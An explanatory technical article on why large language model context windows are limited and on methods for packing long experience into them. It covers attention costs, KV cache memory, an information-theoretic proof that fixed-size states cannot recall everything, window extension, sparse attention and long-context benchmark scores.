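# Fitting very large amounts of experience into a fixed-size context window: methods and limits

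## What a context window holds and why its size is limited

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token and appending it to the text so far. A token is a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Each prediction depends on the model's weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. The context is the text the model receives as input for that prediction. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) counts as context the system's instructions, the task, everything the model has already written and whatever its tools have returned. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

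Context windows have grown from 2,048 tokens, a few pages, in OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to between 200,000 and 1.05 million tokens in the recent models that Belcak and colleagues list. *War and Peace* is about 753,000 tokens long, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that a record of several months at work would take anywhere from tens of millions of tokens to ten billion, depending on whether the record is text or screen captures. Fitting that much experience into a context requires either a far larger window or a way to pack more into the same space. Both have drawbacks that follow from how models use their context.

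### Learning without changing the weights

Training stores information in the model's weights. It runs the model over a very large body of text, measures the error in each prediction, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. This is slow and expensive, but the result carries over to every later conversation. A user can add something to the context in a second, and it affects the very next prediction, but it is gone when the conversation ends. The next conversation starts from the same weights, so the model has to reread anything it should know about the last one.

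A model can still get better at a task from its context alone. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented GPT-3. To show the format, one of their prompts defined an invented animal, the "whatpu", and gave a sentence using the word. It then defined doing a "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, and ended where the next example sentence should come. GPT-3 wrote one about a little sister who "started doing these crazy farduddles" during a game of tag. The researchers had made the word up, so GPT-3 must have got its meaning from the prompt, without any change to its weights.

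Brown and colleagues describe training as an outer loop and in-context learning as an inner loop that runs within a single text. They left open whether the model learns anything new in the inner loop or only recognises patterns from its training. The window's size limited how many examples of a task they could give GPT-3 in the inner loop, typically to between 10 and 100.

### How full attention uses the context

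*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design that most current models use. A transformer is a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. For every token, the layer computes three vectors (lists of numbers) called the query, the key and the value. The key works like a label on the token, the value is the content the token can pass on, and the query encodes what kind of label is relevant at the current position.

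When the model processes token $t$, it multiplies that token's query $q_t$ with the key $k_i$ of every token up to and including $t$. Each product is a score, and a higher score means a better match. The layer divides the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key, which stops long vectors from producing extreme values. It then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one (an operation called softmax) and adds up the values $v_i$ in those proportions:

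$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

If three tokens have scaled scores of 4, 1 and 0, their shares are roughly 94%, 5% and 2%, so the output is almost entirely the value of the best match. This mechanism is called full attention. It keeps every token individually available, so the model can pick out the definition of "farduddle" whether it is ten tokens back or ten thousand.

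Because the shares add up to one, adding tokens reduces the share each existing token gets if its score stays the same. Among a million tokens with score 0, the token with score 4 would get a share of only about 0.005%, and it would need a score near 14 to get half. This toy case doesn't predict how real models will perform, because they have many layers and training can sharpen their scores. But it is one way to see why a growing set of candidates can cause interference and weaken recall of distant text, as described in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

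The computation needed for attention depends on the number of comparisons. Token 1 has one key to compare with, token 2 has two, and token $T$ has $T$, so reading a text takes $1+2+\dots+T=T(T+1)/2$ comparisons, which is on the order of $T^2$. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. After the model has read the text, each new token it writes adds one query, which needs on the order of $T$ comparisons. Vaswani and colleagues knew about the quadratic growth, but they were translating sentences. They pointed out that attention takes less computation than the older recurrent designs when the text has fewer tokens than the model's vectors have numbers, which is usually true of a sentence. For a million tokens, in a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, the same formulas imply that attention takes about 240 times as much computation as a recurrent design.

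Attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons per token grows linearly with length. Each token also passes through all of the model's weights, which takes the same amount of arithmetic at any length. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives formulas that include both parts. For Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, they imply that the 10-millionth token takes about 330 times as much arithmetic as the 10th. The chip maker NVIDIA says the 10-millionth token takes a million times longer to process than the 10th, which is right for attention's comparisons but not for the total.

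### The KV cache

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they never change as the text goes on. Models therefore compute them once and keep them, in a store called the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token. The cache for one token takes up

$$2\times\text{layers}\times\text{key-value heads}\times\text{head dimension}\times\text{bytes per number}$$

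The first 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. Heads are copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side within a layer, each with its own shorter vectors, and the head dimension is the length of those vectors. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and uses 2 bytes per number. That gives 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or about 131 kilobytes, for a piece of text that takes perhaps four bytes on disk.

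Singh's formulas give the following costs for this model on NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of fast memory, if the chip runs at 70% of its peak speed:

| Tokens in context | KV cache | Chips needed to hold the cache | Time for one chip to read the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128,000 | 16.8 GB | 1 | 9 seconds |
| 1 million | 131 GB | 2 | 7 minutes |
| 100 million | 13.1 TB | 164 | 44 days |
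| 10 billion | 1.31 PB | 16,384 | 1,200 years |

The table covers only memory and reading time, not whether the model could make sensible use of ten billion tokens. The reading time is less of an obstacle than it looks, because the 16,384 chips that hold the cache could share the work and finish in about four weeks. If the experience arrives over many months, the reading can also be spread over those months. The memory requirement is harder to avoid, because one user's history occupies all of those chips for as long as it has to stay available.

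A long context slows writing as well as reading. To produce each new token, the chip has to move the entire cache from memory to its processor, and in Singh's accounting the cache of Llama-3-8B becomes a larger load than the weights at about 122,500 tokens. *MosaicKV* (2026) reports consistent figures for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. With eight users at once and a million tokens each, the caches need a terabyte, 64 times the size of the weights, and attention takes up 97.9% of the time per token. On three larger open models, Belcak and colleagues measured a cost per generated token that was 3.6 to 7 times higher with a 256,000-token window than with a 16,000-token one.

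Newer designs shrink the cache by sharing keys and values between heads or compressing them. In the six models Singh compares, the cache takes between 0.07 and 0.82 megabytes per token. The reduction helps a lot at a million tokens, but the cache still grows linearly with the number of tokens, so at ten billion even the smallest of these caches would take up about 700 terabytes.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2026 interview that longer contexts are "an engineering and inference problem" and that nothing prevents them from working. Nothing in the arithmetic rules out a 13-terabyte cache, but providing one for each customer would be impractical.

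### Three different lengths

"Context length" can mean three things, and arguments about long contexts often slide from one to another.

The advertised window is the number of tokens the system accepts before it returns an error or cuts something off. It may differ from the context lengths used in training. Amodei said in the interview with Patel that a company can train a model on short contexts and serve it with long ones, but that quality may then drop.

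Another limit is the length over which the model answers reliably. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models on questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. At the longer length, the median model's accuracy was 10.4 percentage points lower, and that of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of its family, was 26.5 points lower. Much of the loss occurred because most models, given more text, more often made up answers about things that the documents didn't contain.

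The third is the length over which the model still learns from further examples. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this by giving models up to 1,536 sample strings, or about 77,000 tokens, from artificial languages. Two small models with 128,000-token windows, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, stopped improving before they reached that many examples, and their errors later rose. Having learned all they could about the language might explain the plateau, but it can't explain the later rise, because the earlier examples were still in the context.

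A model can still learn well from examples in a very long context even when it often fails to find a particular passage there. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Averaged over lengths up to a million tokens, the model scored 98 out of 100 at classifying new items after seeing many labelled ones. Its score for retrieving particular passages was about 50 over those lengths, down from 85 over lengths up to 128,000. The difference is probably due to redundancy, since a model that overlooks half of several thousand labelled examples still has plenty left, but the answer to a question about one passage is in only one place. A good score on labelled examples is therefore weak evidence that a model could learn from experience in which the important event happened once.

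### Store everything, store a fixed amount, or fetch

A designer has roughly three options for dealing with the growth shown in the table above. The first is to store everything, as full attention does. This does not reduce the growth, but nothing is lost when it is stored, so the model can select what matters after the question arrives.

Another option is to store a fixed amount. The simplest version is sliding-window attention, which keeps the most recent few thousand tokens and drops the rest. Tan and colleagues describe designs that fold the preceding text into a state whose size stays the same however long the text gets, so the ten-billionth token takes no more memory or computation to process than the tenth. The model can then no longer look up individual past tokens. The same limit applies to any method that writes the past into a set number of weights or a summary of bounded length.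 All of these methods have to select what to keep before the question is known.

The remaining option is to keep the past outside the window and fetch parts of it when they are needed. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (Gou, 2026) separates two forms of this that require very different amounts of work. A system can fetch text, which the model must then read again, or it can fetch stored keys and values, which only have to move back into the chip's memory. For a 70-billion-weight model and 128,000 tokens, Singh gives 56.9 seconds for reading the text again and 0.66 seconds for moving the keys and values over an ordinary connection inside a server. Storage outside the chip is cheap, so this gets around most of the memory problem, but the system still has to find what to fetch. It can easily look up what a client said in March if something prompts it to search for that, but a sense of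 what the client tends to like, built up over three hundred small reactions, isn't stored in any one place.

Actual systems mix these. Many recent models use full attention in some layers and a fixed-size state or a sliding window in others.

### Would a long enough context do the work of training?

When Patel asked how an AI system could learn what a video editor picks up in the first six months on a job, Amodei named longer contexts as one of several ideas. Patel suggested "100 million contexts", meaning windows of 100 million tokens. Epoch AI considers a ten-billion-token window as a route to continual learning, in which a model keeps gaining knowledge and skill after its release. The thesis is plainest in the LessWrong post *Or: When Memories Get Good*, which argues that context and memory can substitute for weight updates for most practical purposes.

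Setting aside the resources required, all of this rests on the hypothesis that a model learns as well in context from a hundred million tokens as from a few pages. For that to be true, a lesson that improves the model's work when it stands alone on three pages has to help just as much when it appears forty million tokens into a longer record. Lessons also have to build on one another, so that what the model learned in the first month changes what it can learn in the fifth. Tests on short texts provide little evidence of this, because a few pages don't hold much to build on. Amodei himself called in-context learning a little weaker and more short-term than human learning on the job.

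Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, rejects the hypothesis on this point. He distinguishes keeping track of information, which a longer window helps with, from building new knowledge, which he thinks requires changing the weights. He writes that "there is no context window that can turn GPT-2 into GPT-5". This example is less decisive than it sounds, because GPT-2, a 2019 model, was also poor at learning from short contexts, and the hypothesis is only that long contexts will work as well as short ones. His other example is harder to answer. He expects that a model would fail if its context contained the textbook for a field of science unlike anything in its training data and it were asked to understand, criticise and extend that field.

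*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is something like a small version of that test. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing material that the models were very unlikely to have seen in training, such as the legal system of an invented country or a new programming language, and set 1,899 tasks that depend on it. One model tested without the context solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With the context, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. So the models learned from the context, though not very well, and newer models may do better. The contexts averaged only 10,400 tokens. Even if those models had kept the same ability at a hundred million tokens, they would have failed more than three quarters of such tasks.

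## A proof that a fixed-size memory cannot recall everything

A model with a fixed-size state must discard part of a long text before the question arrives. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (Zhou, 2026) proves that no model can keep both its cost per token and its memory size constant as the text grows and still recall a number of facts proportional to the text's length. The limit on recall is real and easy to calculate, but it does not depend on the cost per token, and other researchers had proved the core of the result two years earlier.

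### The model and the task

Zhou treats a language model as an "online sequence processor". This is a system that reads a text one token at a time and carries a state forward, where the state is everything it retains from the tokens so far. When token $x_t$ arrives, a rule $\delta$ combines it with the old state to make the new one. After the last token, $x_T$, a second rule $\rho$ produces an answer to a question $q$:

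$$s_t=\delta(s_{t-1},x_t),\qquad \text{answer}\sim\rho(s_T,q)$$

Almost any model that reads from left to right fits this description. In a transformer with full attention, the state is the KV cache. In a recurrent design, it is a block of numbers that the model keeps overwriting. The weights are part of the two rules, not the state, so anything the model learned in training takes up no room in the state. The second rule takes only the state and the question as input.

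The test is associative recall, which means returning the value paired with a given key earlier in the text. Keys and values here are ordinary tokens, not the vectors that attention uses. The text contains $n$ pairs, each preceded by a marker, along with random filler. Every key is different, and each value is chosen independently at random from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The text ends with one of the keys, and the model has to give its value. For example, if the text pairs "spoon" with "Tuesday" and "lamp" with "river", and ends with "spoon", the right answer is "Tuesday". General knowledge doesn't help the model because the values are random.

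Zhou defines the three properties as follows:

- Efficiency: the number of arithmetic operations needed to update the state stays below a limit that depends on the width of the model but not on $T$.
- Compactness: the number of bits in the state stays below a limit of the same kind.
- Strong recall: there is a fixed fraction $\gamma$ such that, in every sufficiently long text, the model can recall $\gamma T$ pairs, each with an error probability of at most $\varepsilon$.

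With $\gamma$ at 1%, strong recall means recalling 10,000 pairs from a million tokens and 100 million pairs from ten billion. Taken literally, the task uses single-token keys, so a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens supplies at most 32,768 different keys, too few for the larger case. Using keys made of several tokens solves this without affecting the proof.

### From bits to pairs

The proof compares how many bits of information the state can hold with how many bits correct answers require. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ between two quantities $X$ and $Y$ is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

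The answer depends on the past only through the state, so information about the values passes from the text to the state and then to the answer. By a standard result called the data processing inequality, no step can add information about the values. The answers therefore can't reveal more about the values than the state contains, which is at most $B$ bits.

The next step is to work out how much information a good answer requires. A random choice among $V$ tokens carries $\log_2 V$ bits, so a model that always answers correctly must have kept all of them. For a model that is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, Fano's inequality gives a minimum:

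$$I(v_i;\hat v_i)\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V-h(\varepsilon)\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V-1$$

Here $v_i$ is the true value, $\hat v_i$ is the model's answer, and $h(\varepsilon)$ is the uncertainty, at most one bit, about whether the answer is right.

Because the values are independent, knowing one tells the model nothing about the others. The requirements for the $n$ pairs therefore add up, and their total can't exceed $B$:

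$$n\;\le\;\frac{B}{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V-1}$$

This formula doesn't depend on the length of the text. If $B$ stays fixed while the text grows, the limit on the number of pairs the model can recall stays the same, and strong recall fails.

The published proof has two small gaps. First, its chain omits the key, although the answer depends on both the key and the state. Fixing the keys in advance closes this gap. Second, the denominator can be negative even when accuracy is better than guessing, although Zhou says it is always positive. With 32,768 tokens and an accuracy of 5%, it is −0.25 and the formula is meaningless. The exact form of Fano's inequality covers these cases, and the simple formula is adequate at the accuracies anyone would want.

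### How high the ceiling is

A state of 128 × 128 numbers with 16 bits each holds 262,144 bits. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, $\log_2 V$ is 15. If the model may be wrong 5% of the time, the denominator is 0.95 × 15 − 1 = 13.25, and the model can recall at most about 19,800 pairs. Each pair takes up three tokens including its marker, so a text of about 59,000 tokens can reach this limit. Ten million tokens could hold 3.3 million pairs, of which a model with the same state could recall at most 0.6%.

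A model's ceiling can be higher than this, because it can have many such blocks. Suppose it has 1,024 of them, 32 in each of 32 layers. Together they take up 34 megabytes, which is what the KV cache of Llama-3-8B uses for 256 tokens, and their ceiling is 20 million pairs. Keeping ten billion random tokens exactly, at 15 bits each, would take at least 19 gigabytes, while that KV cache would need 1.31 petabytes for them. So the theorem shows that a state of any given size eventually fails, but not that every fixed-size state must fail on a few months of experience.

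*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound of the same form as this formula for any fixed-size state. The memory has to grow in proportion to the number of pairs and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The paper also proves that a simplified one-layer version of Mamba, a recurrent design, can recall the pairs with high probability using a state that grows at this rate. Trained models recall far fewer pairs than the ceiling allows. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) reports about one recalled pair for every 36 numbers in the state at this vocabulary size, or roughly 455 pairs for a 128 × 128 block.

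### Fifty-two architectures and five small experiments

Zhou sorts 52 architectures and techniques by the three properties. Thirty-five use constant computation and a constant-size state, and therefore lack strong recall. They include Titans and TTT, which update the weights of a small network while reading, because those weights also hold a fixed number of bits. Seven use full attention or something close to it, and have strong recall and a growing state. Five are hybrids that mix recurrent layers with a few full-attention layers, so their state still grows, but more slowly. The last five are techniques for extending the window or speeding up attention, and they take the class of whatever model uses them. Zhou classifies the designs by how computation and memory grow in their equations, not by testing the models.

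The experiments do test models, but tiny ones, most of them with two layers and vectors of 64 numbers. Zhou trained a separate model for each combination of text length and number of pairs, with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and counted a number of pairs as recalled if accuracy reached 90%. The first two experiments measured recall in texts of 20 to 64 tokens:

| Model | Pairs recalled, 32 tokens | Pairs recalled, 64 tokens | State at 64 tokens |
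| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 10 | 16 | 524,288 bits |
| Hybrid, half of its layers attention | 10 | 16 | 589,824 bits |
| Gated linear attention | 9 | 4 | 65,536 bits |
| Linear Transformer | 3 | 1 | 65,536 bits |
| Mamba | 1 | 1 | 65,536 bits |

The transformer and the hybrid recalled the largest number of pairs that Zhou tried at each length, so their true limits may be higher. In the third experiment, the transformer's computation per token and state grew with the length of the text, and it kept recalling one pair for every four or five tokens. The recurrent models used constant computation per token and a constant state, but recalled fewer pairs per token as the text got longer. In the fourth experiment, a four-layer Mamba model recalled one pair from 32 tokens. Replacing one of its layers with attention raised this to seven, and replacing two raised it to ten, the most that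 fit in 32 tokens.

The fifth experiment compared recall with the theoretical ceiling, and every model stayed below it. The best model used about 0.04% of its theoretical capacity. But no model could have exceeded the ceiling in this test, even if the theorem were false. For the Linear Transformer the ceiling is about 18,700 pairs, while a text of 64 tokens has room for only 20 pairs, and a vocabulary of 32 tokens can supply at most 32 different keys at any text length.

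Too little training is a more likely explanation for the recurrent models' low scores in the table than a lack of room in their states. In the first experiment, a version of Mamba with a state four times as large also recalled just one pair. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained linear attention on about 25 times as many examples as were used for Zhou's Linear Transformer, and it recalled about 32 pairs with a state no larger. The result for the hybrids is more informative, because it shows how much a single attention layer can add.

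### The cost per token does no work in the proof

The derivation above uses the limit on state size but not the limit on computation. A model that computed for a year on each token would have the same limit on recall if its state were the same size. A model therefore cannot have both compactness and strong recall, whether or not it is efficient.

Zhou nevertheless says that a model can achieve both compactness and strong recall by giving up efficiency. None of the 52 entries does this, so the evidence is a constructed example of a model that keeps a short summary and rescans the whole text when a question arrives, with the text in "external storage not counted as state". But an online sequence processor answers from its state and the question alone, so this model isn't one, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Later, when discussing retrieval from databases, Zhou counts the database as part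 of the state.

Neither way of counting the stored text produces a three-way conflict. If the text is part of the state, the rescanning model isn't compact, and the only conflict is between memory and recall. If the text doesn't count, a model can have all three properties. It could put the pairs in an external hash table, which finds an entry in about the same time however many it holds. Zhou's appendix uses a hash table to show that efficiency and recall are compatible. Even the rescanning model would qualify, because the definition of efficiency limits the computation for updating the state, not for answering.

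A trade-off remains between memory size and exact recall. More computation per token may help a model use its state better, but it can't increase how much a state of fixed size can hold.

### Earlier proofs

This two-way trade-off was known before 2026. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* that a recurrent model needs a state of at least on the order of $N$ bits to recall $N$ pairs. Zhou nonetheless writes that the literature contained no formal statement or proof of the limitation, and describes this paper, the closest earlier one, as mainly empirical.

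The proof uses a puzzle called the index problem. Alice has a string of $N$ bits. Bob has a position in the string and wants to know the bit there. Alice may send him one message, but she doesn't know which position he has. Earlier work had shown that the length of her message must be proportional to $N$, even if Bob may be wrong a third of the time. Suppose a recurrent model could do associative recall with a state much smaller than $N$ bits. Alice could feed it the pairs (1, first bit), (2, second bit) and so on, and send Bob the resulting state. Bob would enter his position as the key and read off the bit. The state would be a short message that solves the index problem, which contradicts the earlier result.

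Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, used a counting argument to reach a similar limit for copying text. A state of $B$ bits has $2^B$ possible values, so a model can produce at most $2^B$ different copies from it. There are $V^L$ different strings of $L$ tokens, so if $B$ is smaller than $L\log_2 V-1$, the model gets more than half of them wrong. Jelassi and colleagues note that the result is stronger because it puts no limit on the running time of the state updates.

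In *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) extended the limit to recurrent models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Extra reasoning can't recover information the state has lost. They trace this kind of argument to research on streaming algorithms, which read data once with little memory and have been studied since 1980. Zhou adds an explicit number that accounts for accuracy and vocabulary size, which makes calculations like the one for the 128 × 128 block possible.

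### Random facts and real experience

The formula includes $\log_2 V$ because each value is a completely random token. Facts in real experience are easier to predict from one another and from what the model already knows, so they take fewer bits to store. To recall every fact without errors, the 128 × 128 state can hold at most 17,476 facts of 15 bits each, but the limit rises to 262,144 if each fact carries only one bit that the model couldn't have predicted. Facts that follow from a rule, such as a million products that follow from the rules of multiplication, take up no more room than the rule itself.

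In *Key-Value Means*, Goldstein, Singhal and Cheah (2026) saw the effect of redundancy in needle tests, which hide one or more short facts in a long text and ask for them. They trained small models that merge older tokens into a compressed memory. A version with a fixed memory of 256 entries struggled at very long lengths when the filler around the facts was an essay. Filler that repeats the same text is easier for such models, because the repetitions can share entries. The essay was irrelevant to the questions but hard to compress, and there is no guarantee in advance that a model with a fixed-size memory won't need the details.

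The theorem also assumes that the model doesn't know the question in advance. If it did, it could wait for that one key and store only 15 bits. In most work, the model can partly predict what it will be asked. An assistant can guess that a client's deadlines will matter and that the wording of most greetings won't, and it can use its memory accordingly. Reading the text more than once also helps. *Just read twice*, a 2024 paper on recurrent models, derives a minimum state size for a related recall problem and shows that this minimum falls by a factor of $p$ when the model reads the input $p$ times.

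Much of what is useful in experience doesn't require exact recall. Suppose a client accepts or rejects a million suggestions. Remembering every decision could take a million bits, but tracking how often the client says yes takes only two counters of about 20 bits each. The theorem doesn't rule out storing these counters in a fixed-size memory. If learning on the job consists mostly of information such as acceptance rates, habits and general rules, a fixed-size state could in principle hold a great deal of it.

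This has limits, because the model has to start the right counters before it knows which ones it will need. Wen and colleagues proved that even counting how often a token occurred requires memory proportional to the length of the text, if the number of possible tokens grows with the text and the model learns which one to count only at the end. They proved the same for a task that doesn't look like recall, in which the model reads a list of connections between points and decides whether the network is a tree, meaning that exactly one path joins any two points. The answer is a single yes or no, but it can depend on any detail of the list, because a late connection can make an early one decisive. Debugging software can be similar, when an error message in June makes a small change from January important.

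For random facts, only a memory that grows can get past the ceiling, though it can grow more slowly than the text. Another version of the model by Goldstein and colleagues keeps $16\sqrt{N}$ compressed entries for $N$ tokens, or 16,000 entries for a million tokens and 1.6 million for ten billion. This saves a lot of memory, but the share of random facts the model can recall still shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer.

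Storage outside the model avoids this limit for the same reason, since a file of everything the model has read grows with every token. At four bytes per token, ten billion tokens take up 40 gigabytes. Wen and colleagues proved that a recurrent model that can search its earlier text by pattern, or that has a single attention layer added at the end, can in principle solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if it can also write out its reasoning. But the search has to suit the question. They also proved that a small recurrent model whose only tool returns the token that followed a given token can't reliably find the token at a given position, even though the whole text is stored.

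## Keeping every token: windows of one to ten million

A model that keeps the keys and values of every token has memory that grows with the text, so it avoids the recall ceiling of a fixed-size state. Its accuracy still falls long before the window is full. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a window of one million tokens according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The *GPT-6.2 Astra* page on TrustList, a software directory, lists 1,050,000 for OpenAI's strongest model that month. Two young companies offer longer windows. Mirendil (2026) reports a limit of ten million for its coding model Fern, and Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) presents a model with a window of four million.

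### How developers lengthen a window

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, so developers do most of the training on short ones and lengthen them near the end. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on texts of 8,000 tokens, then increased the length to 128,000 in six stages. These stages used about 800 billion of more than 15 trillion training tokens, or roughly 5%. Meta moved to the next length once the model had recovered its scores on short tasks and could retrieve a sentence planted anywhere in the longer text. A model can pass this retrieval test without being able to connect two distant passages.

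Suitable texts are also scarce. *War and Peace* doesn't fill a million-token window, and few documents long enough to fill one require a reader to combine a detail on page 3 with one on page 2,000.

The model also needs the distance between tokens, which most current models encode by rotation. They split each query and key into pairs of numbers, treat each pair as a point on a plane, and turn it by an angle proportional to the token's position. When attention multiplies a query with a key, the positions affect the result only through the difference between the angles, which depends on the distance between the tokens. The fastest pairs turn by a full radian (57 degrees) per token and capture the order of neighbouring words, while the slowest turn by about a ten-thousandth of a radian. In a model trained on texts of 4,000 tokens, the slowest pair turns by at most 0.4 radians (23 degrees) during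 training. At 32,000 tokens it turns by 183 degrees, an angle that did not occur in training.

Rescaling avoids the unfamiliar angles. If the model divides every position by eight, token 32,000 gets the angle that token 4,000 had before. Researchers at Meta used this method in 2023 to stretch the first LLaMA models from 2,048 tokens to 32,768, with about a thousand steps of further training. But rescaling leaves neighbouring tokens only a fraction of a position apart, which blurs their order. Later methods therefore rescale the slow pairs and leave the fast ones unchanged.

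The KV cache of a very long text doesn't fit on one chip, but attention is easy to divide up. Each chip $c$ holds the keys and values of one stretch of text. For a new query, it computes the scores $s_i$ of its own tokens and two sums, and the model then combines the sums from all chips:

$$N_c=\sum_{i\in c}e^{s_i}v_i,\qquad Z_c=\sum_{i\in c}e^{s_i},\qquad \text{output}=\frac{\sum_c N_c}{\sum_c Z_c}$$

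The chips only have to exchange one vector and one number per attention head, not the cache itself, and the result is exactly what a single chip with enough memory would compute. But storing a very long cache takes many chips. *100M Token Context Windows*, a 2024 announcement of a long-context model by the company Magic, calculates that Llama 3.1 405B would need 638 H100 chips per user just to store the cache for 100 million tokens.

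### Reading only a selected few tokens

Spreading the cache over many chips doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. Sparse attention does. It keeps all tokens in the cache, but for each new token it reads only a small selection of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the following selection rule in September 2025 with its model V3.2-Exp:

1. A small extra component, the indexer, computes a short key $k_s$ for every token $s$ and stores it.
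2. When token $t$ arrives, the indexer computes several short queries $q_{t,j}$, each with a weight $w_{t,j}$, and gives every earlier token a score:

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_j w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s)$$

3. The layer picks the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. (ReLU sets negative products to zero.)
4. It runs ordinary attention on those 2,048 tokens and skips the rest.

Each token gets a new selection, so the layer can still return to a passage it skipped for the previous token. DeepSeek first trained the indexer, with full attention still on, to predict which tokens would get large shares of attention. It then turned on selection and trained the whole model further so that the other weights could adapt.

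At a million tokens, attention now makes 2,048 comparisons per new token, about 488 times fewer than before. But the indexer still has to score every earlier token. Its vectors are short and its arithmetic takes little compute, but the total number of scores grows with the square of the length. Subquadratic criticises DeepSeek's rule for this and says that in its own method the work of selecting also grows only in proportion to the length. It reports a saving per attention layer, compared with full attention, of 23 times at 128,000 tokens and 575 times at four million.

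Sparse attention of this kind doesn't save memory, since any token may be needed later. It may help accuracy, because fewer tokens compete for attention. A token with score 4 gets 0.005% of the attention among a million tokens with score 0, and 2.6% among 2,048. But if the indexer doesn't select that token, it gets no attention.

### What the tests require

The simplest needle test has one needle, such as a sentence giving a code number for a city, and the question usually repeats words from it. Chroma, an AI retrieval company, calls this a simple lexical task and considers it unrepresentative of how people use long contexts. A harder variant, called multi-key, adds many sentences of the same form about other cities.

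RULER, a set of 13 tasks from NVIDIA, includes eight needle tasks of this sort. It also has a multi-hop task, in which no single passage contains the answer. The text sets variable X1 to 12345, much later sets X2 equal to X1, and later still sets X3 equal to X2. The model has to list every variable with the value 12345. The remaining tasks involve finding the most frequent words and answering questions about documents. *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability* points out that the questions in one of these tasks come from SQuAD, a 2018 dataset that leading models have effectively solved. The paper adds that most long-context tests pad an existing and often simple task with irrelevant text, because good long material is hard to find.

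MRCR, published by OpenAI, uses a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about tapirs. In the hardest standard version, the request appears eight times, and the model has to reproduce a particular answer, such as the third. Searching for "tapir" would find all eight, so the model also has to track their order. OpenAI scores each response by its similarity to the correct text, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that three quarters of the answers were right.

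In GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, the context is a long list of connections between points whose names are random strings. The "parents" task is to list every point that connects directly to a given point. The other task is a breadth-first search (BFS), in which the model starts at one point, finds its neighbours, then their neighbours, and lists the points a certain number of steps away. The F1 score penalises both missing points and wrong ones.

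### Accuracy against length

*Long Context Benchmarks*, a survey from March 2026, collects scores on MRCR with eight needles. GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 86.0% at 64,000 to 128,000. Its score fell quickly beyond 256,000 tokens, to 57.5% at 256,000 to 512,000 and 36.6% at 512,000 to a million.

| Model | MRCR at 256,000 tokens | MRCR at 1 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
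| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.3% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% (128,000–256,000) | 36.6% (512,000–1 million) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4% | 24.5% |

The ranking of the models is less certain than the decline in their scores. Anthropic tested the Claude models itself and gave them as much time to reason as possible, while an independent site tested the Gemini models under its own standard settings. Such differences can change scores considerably. GPT-5.2, for example, has three scores at around 256,000 tokens, from 63.9% to 77.0%, depending on who tested it and how they averaged the results.

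Later in 2026, Anthropic tested three Claude models on GraphWalks and listed their scores next to those that OpenAI had published for GPT-5.5:

| Model | Parents, 256,000 | Parents, 1 million | BFS, 256,000 | BFS, 1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.9 | 95.5 | 85.7 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
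| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

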